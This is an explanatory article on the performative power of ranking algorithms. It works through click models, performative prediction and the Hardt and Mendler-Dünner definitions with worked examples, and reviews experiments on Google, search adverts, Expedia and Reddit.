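# Performative power of ranking algorithms: how the order of results shapes the clicks a platform records

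## Why does the order of results change the clicks a platform records?

A ranking algorithm is a program that puts items in order, such as web pages on a search engine, products in a shop or videos on a video site. The platform, which is the company that runs the service, records what people click and uses that record to judge and improve the ranking. But the ranking has already influenced those clicks. People click more on items near the top, partly because those items tend to be better and partly because of their position. Researchers use the term "performative power" for how much a platform can change behaviour through choices such as the order of results, and some have measured it on Google and Bing.

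### From a query to the click log

When someone types a query, the platform's software finds candidate pages and selects an arrangement, meaning what the results page shows, including adverts and boxes, and in what order. The user then clicks on something, or on nothing. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, model a search engine as a stream of such events, each consisting of a query, an arrangement and a click. The platform's record of these events is its click log.

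Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, explain that a search engine can pay editors to label pages as relevant or irrelevant, but the labels are expensive and go out of date. For example, the right answer to "presidential election" changes every few years. Clicks are cheap to collect and reflect what people want now, so search engines use them to tune their settings, compare ranking methods, and provide a direct signal for ranking.

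The usual summary of a log is the click-through rate. Chapelle and Zhang divide the number of clicks on a page by the number of times the engine showed it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues record an event only when somebody clicks, so their denominator leaves out searches without clicks and their rates are higher than they would be if every search counted. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

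### Why people click near the top

Joachims, Granka and colleagues at Cornell University asked students to answer ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). The researchers obtained full recordings for 29 students in the first phase. On average, the students read from the top down. They reached the first two results almost at once but took much longer to reach the third. Attention fell again after about the sixth result, where the screen typically ended and scrolling began. A result that nobody looks at gets no clicks, so this reading habit alone produces a position effect, which is a change in clicks on an item caused only by moving it to another place on the page.

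The students viewed the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first, so reading habits do not fully explain their clicks. To test whether Google's first result was simply better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants in a second phase, and had judges compare the short descriptions that Google shows for each page. In Google's own order, among searches with a click on exactly one of the top two results, the click went to the first result in 19 of 20 searches when the judges preferred it, and to the second in only 2 of 7 when they preferred that one. On the swapped pages where the judges preferred the second result, 10 clicks went to the first and 7 to the second. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because users seem to take a high position as a sign of quality. The counts are small, and only five people with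 usable eye recordings saw the swapped order.

The quality of the results still affected clicks in the same experiment. A third group of students saw Google's results in reverse order. They clicked further down the page, at an average position of 4.03 compared with 2.66 in the normal order, and less often, 0.64 times per query compared with 0.80.

It is less clear how much users' trust in the ranking affects what they click. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust*, found that college students strongly favoured higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Position influenced what these students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked. Even so, Google's top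 result drew about 80% of first clicks when shown first and about 55% when shown second. Most of the participants studied library and information science, and the researchers suspect that this training made them more careful than other users. The two experiments found position effects of different sizes among people who look at both results, and neither is large enough to settle the question.

Time is the other constraint. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the page people were looking for at different positions in the results. When it was low in the list, people searched for longer and found it less often.

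*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models how a perfectly rational user would respond to the effort of looking at more results. Each further look takes a fixed amount of effort, and the user knows that the platform has sorted the results by an imperfect estimate of relevance. She stops when her best find so far is good enough compared with what she expects from the rest of the page. Clicking near the top is rational for her because the order carries information about relevance. A position effect therefore doesn't prove that users are gullible or that the ranking is bad. In Ma's model, a more informative ranking also leaves the platform with less evidence about lower results, because users stop at the first result more often.

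### A page with two results

The standard way to put numbers on all this is the position-based click model. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, attribute its continued use to its combination of simplicity and effectiveness. It splits the probability of a click into two factors:

probability of a click = e × r

Here e is the probability that a user looks at an item, which depends only on its position, and r is the item's appeal, the probability that a user who looks at it clicks it. Appeal depends on the item and the query, not on position.

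Take a page with two results, A and B. Every user looks at position 1, so e is 1 there. Half of them look at position 2, so e is 0.5. Result A has an appeal of 0.5 and result B an appeal of 0.6, which makes B the more attractive of the two. A user may click both, as happened in a few of the searches that Joachims and colleagues recorded, and the model treats the two clicks as independent. As a share of all searches, the platform would then record the following:

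| Order shown | Click on A | Click on B | Clicks on both | No click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B first | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Suppose the platform shows A first in 1,000 searches. The log will hold about 500 clicks on A and 300 on B. An analyst who takes these figures at face value will conclude that users prefer A and leave it on top. If the platform had started with B first, the log would hold about 600 clicks on B and 250 on A, and the same analyst would conclude that users prefer B by a wide margin. The second conclusion is correct, but the analyst's method can't establish it, because it favors whichever result was already first.

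Studying a single log more closely doesn't help much either. A click rate of 0.30 for B in position 2 could equally mean that B has an appeal of 0.6 and half the users noticed it, or that it has an appeal of 0.3 and everybody noticed it. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that nobody can directly observe whether users notice an item or how much it appeals to them, and that many combinations of the two usually explain the same clicks. Chapelle and Zhang note that an estimate needs data in which the same page has appeared in different positions. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) notes that a program that learns from raw clicks without some correction will give too much credit to items that the previous ranking placed high.

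The model leaves out a good deal, including the difference between a result's appeal and its quality. Users decide whether to click before they see the page behind the link, so B's 0.6 might come from a catchy title. Chapelle and Zhang therefore separate perceived relevance from actual relevance.

The model also assumes that users are equally likely to look at position 2 whichever result is in position 1. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine to test several explanations of the position effect. A "cascade" model, in which the user reads downwards and stops at the first click, best fit the data for the top few positions. With A first, the cascade model gives B a rate of (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.30, as before. With B first, it gives A a rate of (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20, where the position-based model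 gives 0.25. An analyst could not tell the two models apart from the A-first click-through rates alone, but could do so by counting the searches with clicks on both results, which make up 15% of searches under the position-based model and none under the cascade model. The choice of model matters little for the two-result page, because under either one the platform records a higher click-through rate for whichever result is on top.

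### Predictions that change what they predict

A platform that puts A first predicts that users want A, and the top position then brings A extra clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the word performativity for this influence of a prediction on the behaviour it is meant to predict. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. A prediction can also defeat itself, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it. The two-result page is a self-fulfilling case, because whichever result the platform predicts will get more clicks, A or B, is also the one it puts first, and the top position makes the prediction come true.

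In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because people would act on any forecast published with enough authority, and their actions would change the outcome. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) describes the contrast he had in mind between the social world and the physical world, where an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse does not affect the moon's motion.

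In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, argued that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and choose a forecast that remains true after publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the reasoning for an outcome between 0 and 1. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes.

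Suppose the share of drivers who take a certain road is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the forecast share. If the forecast is 0.2, the actual share is 0.68, but if the forecast is 0.5, the actual share is also 0.5. The second forecast is a counterexample to Morgenstern's claim that publishing a forecast must make it wrong. An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad outcome, though, such as a traffic jam when half the drivers take the same road. Similarly, a ranking is performatively stable if it appears best when judged by the clicks it produced.

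Machine learning research did not address any of this for decades. Its standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source that predictions cannot change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit Juan Perdomo and colleagues with founding a field in 2020 that drops this assumption.

### What each order would have produced

The central concept in that field is the distribution map, a rule that assigns to each model or ranking the data the platform will observe after putting it into use. For the two-result page, the map has two entries, which are the two rows of the table. It gives rates of 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B when A is first, and 0.25 for A and 0.60 for B when B is first. If the rows were identical, there would be no performativity, and the platform could judge either order from either log.

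The map does not identify causes, since trust, haste and Ma's rational stopping could all lead to the same two rows. In its basic form, it also does not depend on earlier rankings, so the same ranking yields the same data whenever the platform uses it. This is a simplification, because people who keep finding poor results at the top may learn to read further down. Researchers have proposed many extensions to this form.

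A distribution map describes a whole population of searches. The equivalent for a single search is the potential outcome, which is what the same user, with the same query, would have done under another order. For example, suppose two people both saw result A above result B and clicked only A. One read both results and would have chosen A in any position, while the other clicks whatever comes first. Their log entries are identical, but they would have behaved differently if B had been first. A single search can't be shown in two orders at once, so one of the two outcomes stays unknown for each person.

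Averages over many searches are easier to measure, provided that each search is randomly assigned an order of results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did this with a browser extension that randomly changed the order of Google's results. Google's first result received 43% of the recorded clicks in its usual place, and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second.

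## What is performative power, and how does it apply to a ranking?

Performative power is a general measure built on differences like the one the browser extension caused when it swapped Google's top two results. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed it in *Performative Power* (2022) for digital platforms, where economists find the usual tests of market power hard to apply. Those tests rely on prices or on a company's share of a clearly defined market, but many platforms charge their users nothing and serve several groups at once.

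### The definition

The formula for performative power, P, is:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u in U of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out. U is a population of people who deal with the platform, and u is one of them. The data point z(u) describes what u does now, under the current algorithm. F is the set of actions open to the platform, such as other ways of ranking, and z_f(u) is the potential outcome, or what u would do under action f. The function dist expresses the difference between the two as a number. E averages over chance, because the same person may click on one occasion and not on another. The sum divided by |U|, the size of the population, averages over people. The supremum, written sup, is then the largest of these averages across all the actions in F. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that no action exceeds, a distinction that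 matters only when F is infinite.)

Distances are never negative, so opposite changes do not cancel out. Suppose a new algorithm made half of a video site's viewers watch an extra hour a week and the other half watch an hour less. Average viewing would stay the same, but P would be at least one hour.

P measures what the platform could cause, whether or not it does so. A company that never changes its ranking may have as much performative power as one that adjusts it daily. An investigator therefore doesn't need to know what the company is trying to maximise or whether it succeeds, but she has to choose U, F, z and dist, and the result depends on all four.

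### One swap, several answers

Take the two-result page again, with A first. Let the population be the 1,000 searches and let a swap be the platform's only possible action. Every search in that example has the same click probabilities, so the average change equals the change for a single search. P then depends on the outcome the investigator picks:

| Outcome | A first | B first | P |
|---|---|---|---|
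| Click probability of A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Click probability of B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Both probabilities, with the two changes summed | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Expected number of clicks on the page | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

All four figures are correct. The owner of page A, who would lose half of her visitors, cares about the 0.25. For a platform that earns the same amount from every click, only the 0.05 matters. The 0.55 counts a user who moves from A to B twice, once for the lost click and once for the gained one, so it does not mean that 55% of users behave differently.

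Hardt and colleagues use the summed version to analyse how a platform arranges items. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a narrower definition in their experiment. Their population is a set of search queries, the actions are arrangements of the results page, and the outcome is whether the user clicks the result that the search engine itself would have put first. They describe performative power as "a family of definitions" and leave the choice among them to the investigator, who needs to know the market well to choose sensibly.

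P also depends on whether the outcome is a click probability or the click itself. If z(u) is 1 when the user clicks A and 0 otherwise, P is the share of searches in which the swap changes that result. If everyone who would click A in second place would also click it in first place, the swap changes 25% of searches. If instead everyone who would click A in second place would ignore it in first place, the swap changes 75% of searches, because 50% lose a click on A and another 25% gain one. The click-through rates are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which case holds.

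The action set matters just as much. If the platform could also remove A from the page, A's click probability would fall to zero and P for that outcome would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. Adding actions never lowers P, so an investigator who allows drastic ones will find high power on almost any platform. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues considered only modest rearrangements that a search engine could plausibly make.

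Enlarging the population can have the opposite effect. If U also included 1,000 searches on another search engine, which the swap does not affect, the 0.25 would drop to 0.125.

### Viewers and creators

The main example in *Performative Power* is a video site such as YouTube or Twitch, which predicts how valuable each channel is to each viewer and recommends accordingly. If the population is the viewers, z(u) might be the time viewer u spends on one genre, such as radical content, and the distance is the difference in viewing time. P is then the largest average change in time spent on that genre that the platform could cause by changing its recommendations.

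The population could instead be the people who make the videos, with z(u) describing a channel, including the length, type and description of its videos. Creators adjust these features to improve their ranking, so a change in how the platform predicts value can change the videos. A distance meant to capture the burden on creators should weight each change by the effort and expense it requires, while one meant to capture the effect on the audience should weight it by the harm to viewers. The two distances would give very different values of P if, for example, longer videos took a creator days of extra work but made little difference to viewers.

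Creators do seem to respond in this way. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes earlier research in which some creators thought that recommendation algorithms favoured provocative content and changed what they made to match. Their beliefs about the algorithm drove the change, so a platform may be able to influence creators through announcements even if the ranking stays the same. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies a similar case, in which institutions let people adapt to one model but use another to decide outcomes. To capture this kind of influence, F would have to include announcements as well as algorithms.

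Measuring performative power also requires choosing how long to wait after the order changes, because clicks respond within seconds but creators may need months to adapt. *CHASE* (2026) simulates this slower process. A language model ranks a pool of documents, a program identifies the features that go with a high rank, and another language model rewrites documents to match them, round after round. The ranker never changes, so the simulation shows how content adapts to a single ranker. Measuring performative power would require comparing that content with what the same creators would produce under another ranker, after a stated number of rounds.

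A platform's influence over creators can also benefit some of its audience. In the economic model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform can send viewers some content that is not worth their attention. The larger audience gives creators a reason to improve their work, and viewers who value that work more then get better content. P would reflect the change in quality but not who gained and who lost. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat power and harm separately, and regard a high P as a reason to investigate further. The two-result page is a simple case of power without harm, because P is 0.25 even though the swap puts the more appealing result on top.

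### Learning and steering

A platform can improve on its own objective in two ways. It can learn what people already do and fit its predictions to that, or it can steer people toward behavior that makes the objective easier to achieve.

Researchers usually express the objective as a loss, a number that is lower when the platform does better. Suppose the platform with the two-result page wants people to click the first result, and records a loss of 1 for every search in which they don't. With A first, the average loss is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. B's click-through rate in the log from that order is 0.30, so the platform estimates that putting B first would give a loss of 0.70, and it keeps A on top. But if it did put B first, B's click-through rate would rise to 0.60 and the loss would be 0.40.

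Hardt and colleagues split the loss after deployment into two parts:

loss after deployment = loss on recorded data + change in loss because the data change

This gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for B first and 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 for A first, because the log already comes from the A-first order. Ordinary machine learning minimises only the loss on recorded data. Hardt and colleagues call this ex-ante optimisation. Ex-post optimisation minimises the whole sum, and the choice with the lowest sum, here B first, is performatively optimal. To find it, a platform needs to know how people would react to each option, either from randomised experiments or from an explicit model of the distribution map.

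In this example, steering only means showing people the result they like better. Hardt and colleagues also give less benign examples. A video site could reward creators for consistency so that their audiences become easier to predict, or it could recommend addictive content to keep people watching. The split does not distinguish between these cases, because it measures only how the platform's own loss changes.

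### How much steering can gain

Proposition 1 in *Performative Power* limits what a platform can gain from ex-post optimisation. If it trains a model on recorded data and deploys it, then:

loss of the trained model after deployment ≤ lowest achievable loss after deployment + 4 × L × P

If the data move by some distance, the loss changes by at most L times that distance. P has to cover every model the platform might choose and all the data that enter the loss.

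By the definition of P, the data under any available model lie within an average distance P of the current data, so the data under any two models lie within 2P of each other. The trained model's loss can therefore be at most 2LP higher after deployment than on the recorded data. On the recorded data, its loss is no higher than the performatively optimal model's, because training minimizes that loss. The optimal model's loss on the recorded data is in turn at most 2LP higher than on the data it would itself produce. After deployment, the trained model's loss therefore exceeds the optimal model's by at most 4LP. Each gap can be as large as 2LP because the recorded data may come from an older model. If they come from the model in use now, each gap is at most LP and the total is at most 2LP.

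In the two-result example, L is 1 and P is 0.55 with the summed distance, so the bound is 4 × 1 × 0.55 = 2.2. This bound isn't informative, because the platform's actual gain from choosing B over A is 0.10 and the loss can never exceed 1. The bound is more useful when P is small. If P were 0.01, steering could lower the average loss by at most 0.04.

If P is zero, the data stay the same whatever the platform does, and learning from its records is the best it can do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a platform to a price taker, a firm that has to accept the market price, and one with positive power to a price maker. They add that the bound is not necessarily tight. A platform with high power may gain little from steering, because people may react strongly in ways that hardly affect its loss. For example, a platform that cares only about total clicks would gain 0.05 clicks per search from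 the swap, even though the click probabilities of the two results change by 0.55 in total.

The proposition compares the best possible choices, so it assumes that the platform has enough data and searches well enough to find the model with the lowest loss on the recorded data. It also assumes that nothing else changes people's behaviour in the meantime, and that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the loss.

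Proposition 1 is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires an upper bound on P and an experiment with one swap gives only a lower bound. A small measured effect therefore doesn't prove that a platform has little to gain from steering.

### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues used a model called strategic classification to study how P depends on the market. In this model, an algorithm accepts or rejects people based on their features, and people who know the rule change their features if they would gain more from acceptance than they would lose by changing. On a video site, the people could be creators and acceptance could mean a place in the recommendations.

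Suppose a place is worth five hours of work to a creator. If she has no alternative, she will spend up to five hours adapting her videos to the platform's rule. If another outlet offers her something worth two hours of work with no extra effort, she will spend at most three. If the alternative is worth five hours or more, she won't adapt at all and the platform has no power over her.

In general, when distance is measured by the effort of adapting, P is at most twice the surplus the platform offers over the alternative. The bound is doubled because a creator may have already spent three hours adapting in one direction and would spend three more in another under a new rule. A monopoly therefore has the most power when people have no other platform to use, though it has none if its service is no better than going without.

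Personalisation raises P, because a single rule rarely affects everyone equally. Suppose three creators make videos of 4, 9 and 12 minutes, each is willing to add at most 3 minutes to get recommended, and the platform currently has no length requirement. If it sets a minimum of 12 minutes, the first creator gives up, the second adds 3 minutes and the third changes nothing, for an average change of 1 minute. No other single minimum does better. With separate minimums of 7, 12 and 15 minutes, all three add 3 minutes, so the average is 3. Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform that can set a separate rule for each person reaches the highest P that people's willingness to adapt allows.

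Competition lowers performative power. If people spread themselves evenly and at random over ten platforms, each platform can influence only the tenth of the population that chose it, so its power is at most a tenth of a monopoly's. As the number of platforms grows, each has less to gain from steering people and ends up behaving much like a platform that only learns from the data the market produces. If the ten platforms colluded, together they would have the full power of a monopoly.

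Two platforms can be enough to bring P to zero when people always choose the better offer and the services are perfect substitutes. In this version of the model, each platform sets a bar for acceptance, earns a fixed amount for every suitable person it accepts and loses the same amount for every unsuitable one. People join whichever platform has the lower bar, so the platforms undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If one platform then raises its bar, everyone moves to its rival, whose bar has not changed, so nobody has a reason to behave differently. Lowering the bar would change behaviour, but Hardt and colleagues exclude it from F because it would lose money.

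The result resembles Bertrand competition, in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price only covers their costs. The result depends heavily on that exclusion, since a platform willing to lose money for a while would still have power. The platforms still influence people when P is zero, because people work to meet the threshold both platforms use. Neither platform can change that threshold on its own without losing its users or money.

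### How far this applies to rankings

These results carry over to rankings only in part. In the model, each creator is measured against a bar, regardless of how the others do. In a ranking only one item can be first, so creators who all improve their videos may end up in the same order as before. Creators in the model also know the rule exactly and respond with perfect rationality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this produces abrupt jumps in behaviour that often don't match what people do. For example, a creator who needs slightly more than three hours to reach the bar does nothing, while one who needs slightly less does all the work.

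People who use a search engine fit the model even less well, because they choose a link and have no features to adapt. A close counterpart of the personalisation result still holds for them and follows directly from the definition of P. Suppose that swapping results 1 and 2 changes the chosen outcome by 0.3 on half of all queries and by 0.1 on the other half, and that placing an advert above result 1 changes it by 0.1 on the first half and by 0.3 on the second. Applying either change to every query gives an average of 0.2, but a platform that can pick the stronger change for each query reaches 0.3.

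The result on competition is harder to apply to rankings. A rival search engine can limit a platform's power over clicks only if users notice that the order has become worse and are willing to switch. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues asked for feedback in an initial test of their extension and found no indication that people had noticed the changes. In the main experiment, the order of results affected clicks on both Google and Bing, although the Bing sample was small. These findings don't contradict the theorem, because Google and Bing are not perfect substitutes and the theorem concerns people who compare both platforms' rules before choosing one. But they do mean that a competitor's existence is weak evidence that a search engine lacks power over what its users click.

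## How can an outsider measure the power of a ranking?

Performative power, P, is defined as the largest effect among all the rankings a platform could use, and a researcher outside Google or Expedia can't test them all. But because P is a supremum, the average change from any single action in F is a lower bound on it. If swapping the top two results changes the chosen outcome by 0.25 on average, P is at least 0.25.

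A large effect proves that the platform has high power, but the researcher may have picked a weak action, so a small effect is only weak evidence of low power. The action has to belong to F.

The bound also applies to the true effect, but an experiment only estimates that effect. If the estimate is 0.25 and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.30, a careful researcher claims 0.20. If she tests ten arrangements and reports only the largest estimate, she has to be more careful, because the largest of ten noisy estimates is probably too high.

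### Swapping the top two items for everyone

Researchers had measured position effects for years before anyone defined performative power (P). Hardt and colleagues developed the discrete display design, a method that turns those measurements into lower bounds on P.

The model starts with a platform that has two display slots. A score function gives each item a score for each viewer, and a fixed rule shows the two highest-scoring items in order. The platform can act only by changing the scores. Its set of possible actions, F, contains every score function that changes no current score by more than a given limit. That limit is the largest difference between any viewer's top two scores.

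Suppose items A and B have scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for one viewer, and 0.7 and 0.4 for another. The larger difference is 0.3, so the platform may move any score by up to 0.3. Exchanging the scores of A and B moves them by 0.1 for the first viewer and 0.3 for the second, so F includes a score function that swaps the two items for both viewers. P is therefore at least as large as the effect of that swap. A single viewer with a wide difference enlarges F for all viewers, so the permitted changes are small only if the top two scores are close for every viewer.

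The outcome z(u) is a list of probabilities, one for each item that viewer u might choose and one for choosing nothing. The distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute changes. Hardt and colleagues then keep only one entry, the item that was originally on top. A change in one entry can't exceed the sum of all the changes, so P is at least the average change in the probability of choosing the top item. Their Theorem 8 concludes:

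P ≥ position effect

This bound is cautious when a user clicks at most one result, as in the cascade model of the two-result page. Swapping the results there lowers A's click probability from 0.50 to 0.20, raises B's from 0.30 to 0.60, and leaves the probability of no click at 0.20. The position effect on A is 0.30, but the summed change is 0.60. In general, if a user clicks at most one result, the probabilities in each list, including that of no click, add up to 1. Any probability the top item loses must therefore go to other results or to no click, so P is at least twice the position effect.

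### When one person's results affect another's clicks

Most studies measure what happens when some people see a different page, while P concerns a change for the whole population. To infer P from these studies, Hardt and colleagues assume non-interference, which means that if two score functions show a viewer the same items in the same order, she behaves the same way under both, whatever other viewers see.

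This assumption can fail. Suppose a hotel site swaps its top two hotels for 1% of its visitors, and hotel A loses a quarter of its clicks from them. If the site made the same change for everyone, hotel B might fill up and drop out of the results, and A would win back some of those clicks. The full change would have a smaller effect than the one measured in the experiment, so the measured effect would not be a valid lower bound. Interference can also strengthen an effect. If viewers share the videos they watch, moving a video up for everyone brings it extra views from their friends. The bound still holds, but it understates the platform's power.

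A similar problem arises in search within a single person's history, because the results she saw earlier can change how she reads later pages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension that gave the same person different arrangements for different queries, so they assumed that changing one results page would not affect clicks on later ones. They kept their changes small partly to make this assumption plausible. Their figures describe reactions to occasional, unnoticed changes, and users might adapt if a search engine reordered its results permanently.

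### From click-through rates to a bound on power

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extended Theorem 8 from swaps to any change of arrangement, including the addition of adverts or boxes. They use a quantity called the performativity gap:

δ = click-through rate under the changed arrangement − click-through rate under the current one

Under the position-based model, swapping the results on the two-result page with A first gives A a gap of 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 and B a gap of 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30. Algorithmic distortion, β, is a related measure of an item's loss as a share of its original clicks. For A it is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. Results with the same distortion can have very different gaps. A result that falls from 2 clicks per 100 searches to 1 also has a distortion of 0.5, but its gap is only −0.01.

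Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connect the gap to P in their Theorem 1. The outcome is again 1 for a click on the search engine's usual first result and 0 otherwise. The proof needs only a few lines. For any arrangement a that the platform could use:

P ≥ average over queries of E| click now − click under a |

≥ average over queries of | probability of a click now − probability under a |

≥ | click-through rate now − click-through rate under a | = | δ(a) |

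The first line repeats the lower-bound argument. The second holds because the average size of a change is never smaller than the size of the average change. The third applies the same fact across queries.

In the published theorem, P is at least the largest δ, not the largest |δ|, because the last line of the proof drops the absolute value. A demoted result usually has a negative δ. When the extension swapped Google's top two results, the first result's δ was 0.24 − 0.43 = −0.19. The published bound would then be P ≥ −0.19, which is true of any platform because P can't be negative. With the absolute value restored, the bound becomes P ≥ 0.19.

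Each inequality can lose information. Going from clicks to click probabilities loses the number of individual searches that change, which can't be calculated from click-through rates. Averaging over queries can lose even more. Suppose a new picture box raises the click probability of the result beneath it by 0.10 on half of all queries, by drawing attention to that result, and lowers it by 0.10 on the other half, by taking clicks from it. The changes cancel, so the gap is zero, but P is at least 0.10.

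A researcher who suspects this can sort the queries into groups before looking at the clicks, for example shopping queries and all others, and then average the absolute gaps of the groups. This gives a valid bound that is at least as high as the overall one. Very small groups can inflate the estimate, though. Even if the arrangement has no effect, chance makes each group's measured gap a little above or below zero, and taking absolute values makes all of these errors look like power.

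### Search adverts that narrowly won or lost a slot

Hardt and colleagues illustrate Theorem 8 with an example from advertising. *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2015) examines how many extra clicks an advert gains from a higher slot on Google. Comparing average click-through rates across slots gives a biased answer because Google assigns slots by auction. It ranks adverts by the advertiser's bid and by a quality score that depends mainly on how many clicks it expects the advert to get. Adverts in the top slot would therefore attract more clicks than the others even if they all appeared in the same slot.

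Narayanan and Kalyanam argue that an advertiser can't remove this bias by bidding at random, because the ad's slot also depends on what competitors bid. A random bid wins the top slot more often when competitors bid low, and shoppers may behave differently at those times.

They used a regression discontinuity design instead, which compares occasions when an advert's score was just high enough for the top slot with occasions when it just missed. The two sets of occasions should be alike in everything except the slot. Hardt and colleagues give the equation as:

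y = α + ξ·I + γ₁·z + γ₂·z·I + g(k)

Here y is the click-through rate, I is 1 if the advert is in slot 1 and 0 if it is in slot 2, z is the score that decides the slot, and g(k) accounts for differences between keywords. The terms with γ₁ and γ₂ fit a straight line on each side of the threshold, so the gradual rise in clicks with the score doesn't count as an effect of position. The position effect is ξ, the jump between the two lines at the threshold.

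This design requires the scores of competing adverts, which an advertiser normally can't see. According to a Stanford business school article about the study (Zimmerman, 2015), the researchers had data from four large retailers that had once competed. One had bought the other three, but for a while they kept running separate advertising campaigns.

Moving an advert from slot 2 to slot 1 added 0.0048 clicks per impression (one showing of the advert). The average click-through rate in slot 2 was 0.02326, so the move raised clicks per 1,000 impressions from about 23 to about 28, a gain of about 21%. Hardt and colleagues treat each query as a separate viewer and conclude that P ≥ 0.0048. In terms of distortion, an advert that dropped from slot 1 to slot 2 would lose about 17% of its clicks, because the loss is measured against the higher rate in slot 1.

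The advert study's bound of 0.0048 isn't comparable with the 0.19 for Google's first ordinary result. People rarely click adverts, so even removing the top advert would change its click-through rate by less than 0.03. The advert study also counts every impression, while the browser experiment counts only searches that ended in a click.

The effect of moving up one slot varied a great deal down the page, as Zimmerman reports:

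| Move | Increase in clicks |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | about 20% |
| 3 to 2 | none |
| 4 to 3 | 10.7% |
| 6 to 5 | 16.7% |
| 7 to 6 | 19.5% |
| 8 to 7 | none |

Narayanan thinks that slot 3 did well because it was level with the first ordinary result. A researcher who had tested only the move from slot 3 to slot 2 would have found no effect and might have wrongly concluded that Google had no power over clicks on adverts. Simple comparisons of averages would have overstated that power, since the true effects were sometimes only a third or a quarter as large. A figure inflated in this way can be higher than P, so it cannot serve as a lower bound.

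The design's main weakness is that it measures the effect only where two adverts had almost the same score, while Theorem 8 requires the average effect over the whole population. The bound therefore holds for near-ties, and extending it to all queries assumes that position matters about as much when one advert is far ahead. The data also come from four retailers in one product category and from an old page layout with adverts down the right-hand side.

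The effect is probably not uniform. Narayanan and Kalyanam found stronger effects for smaller advertisers and for consumers with little experience of the advertiser, and weaker ones on weekends and for keywords that named a specific brand or product. A platform that chose which adverts to demote could therefore have a larger effect than the average. The position-based click model leaves out this variation. Because e depends only on the position, the model assumes that moving up multiplies every advert's click-through rate by the same factor. Goldman and Rao, two researchers at Microsoft, point out that the theory behind these auctions makes that assumption too.

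The measured power also depends on which outcome is chosen. Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith (2011), in *Location, Location, Location*, randomised the bids in one online retailer's campaign, an approach that Narayanan and Kalyanam criticise. Ads lower in the list got fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks led to a purchase. If this is right, a platform has less power over an advertiser's sales than over visits to the advertiser's website.

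### Hotels in random order

Randomising the order of results avoids the problem of selection, but normally only the platform can do it. Outsiders can use the data if the platform publishes them. Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018), which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite as earlier work on position effects, uses public data from the travel site Expedia, where some customers saw hotels in random order. Hotels higher on the page attracted more clicks, but among the hotels that people clicked, position did not affect which one they booked. On this evidence, Expedia's power over bookings comes from influencing which hotels people look at.

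A random order gives every hotel the same chance of being first, so a difference in clicks between positions can't be due to better hotels being on top. But P measures changes from the platform's current order, in which the top hotel is presumably more attractive than average. Under the position-based model, moving a hotel from a slot that every user sees to one that half of them see reduces its clicks per search by 0.10 if its appeal is 0.2, and by 0.25 if its appeal is 0.5. The random-order figure would then understate the effect of demoting the hotel Expedia usually ranks first. It would probably still be a valid lower bound, as long as the hotels near the top didn't sell out.

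### A social media feed on a screenshot

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, rebuilt the page themselves. They copied the "popular" feed of Reddit, a discussion site, at five moments in July 2025 and made screenshots of the same ten posts in different orders. They rotated the posts instead of shuffling them, so each post appeared at all ten ranks but mostly kept the same neighbours. Each of 585 American participants saw three feeds and had two minutes per feed to choose one to three posts they wanted to read more about.

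The participants saw 1,755 feeds and chose the first post in 36% of them (628), the second in 29% and the ninth in 22%. If Reddit could rotate its feed in the same way, and people behaved as they did in the study, moving the first post to ninth place would reduce its chance of being chosen by about 14 percentage points. P for that outcome would then be at least 0.14, before allowing for sampling error.

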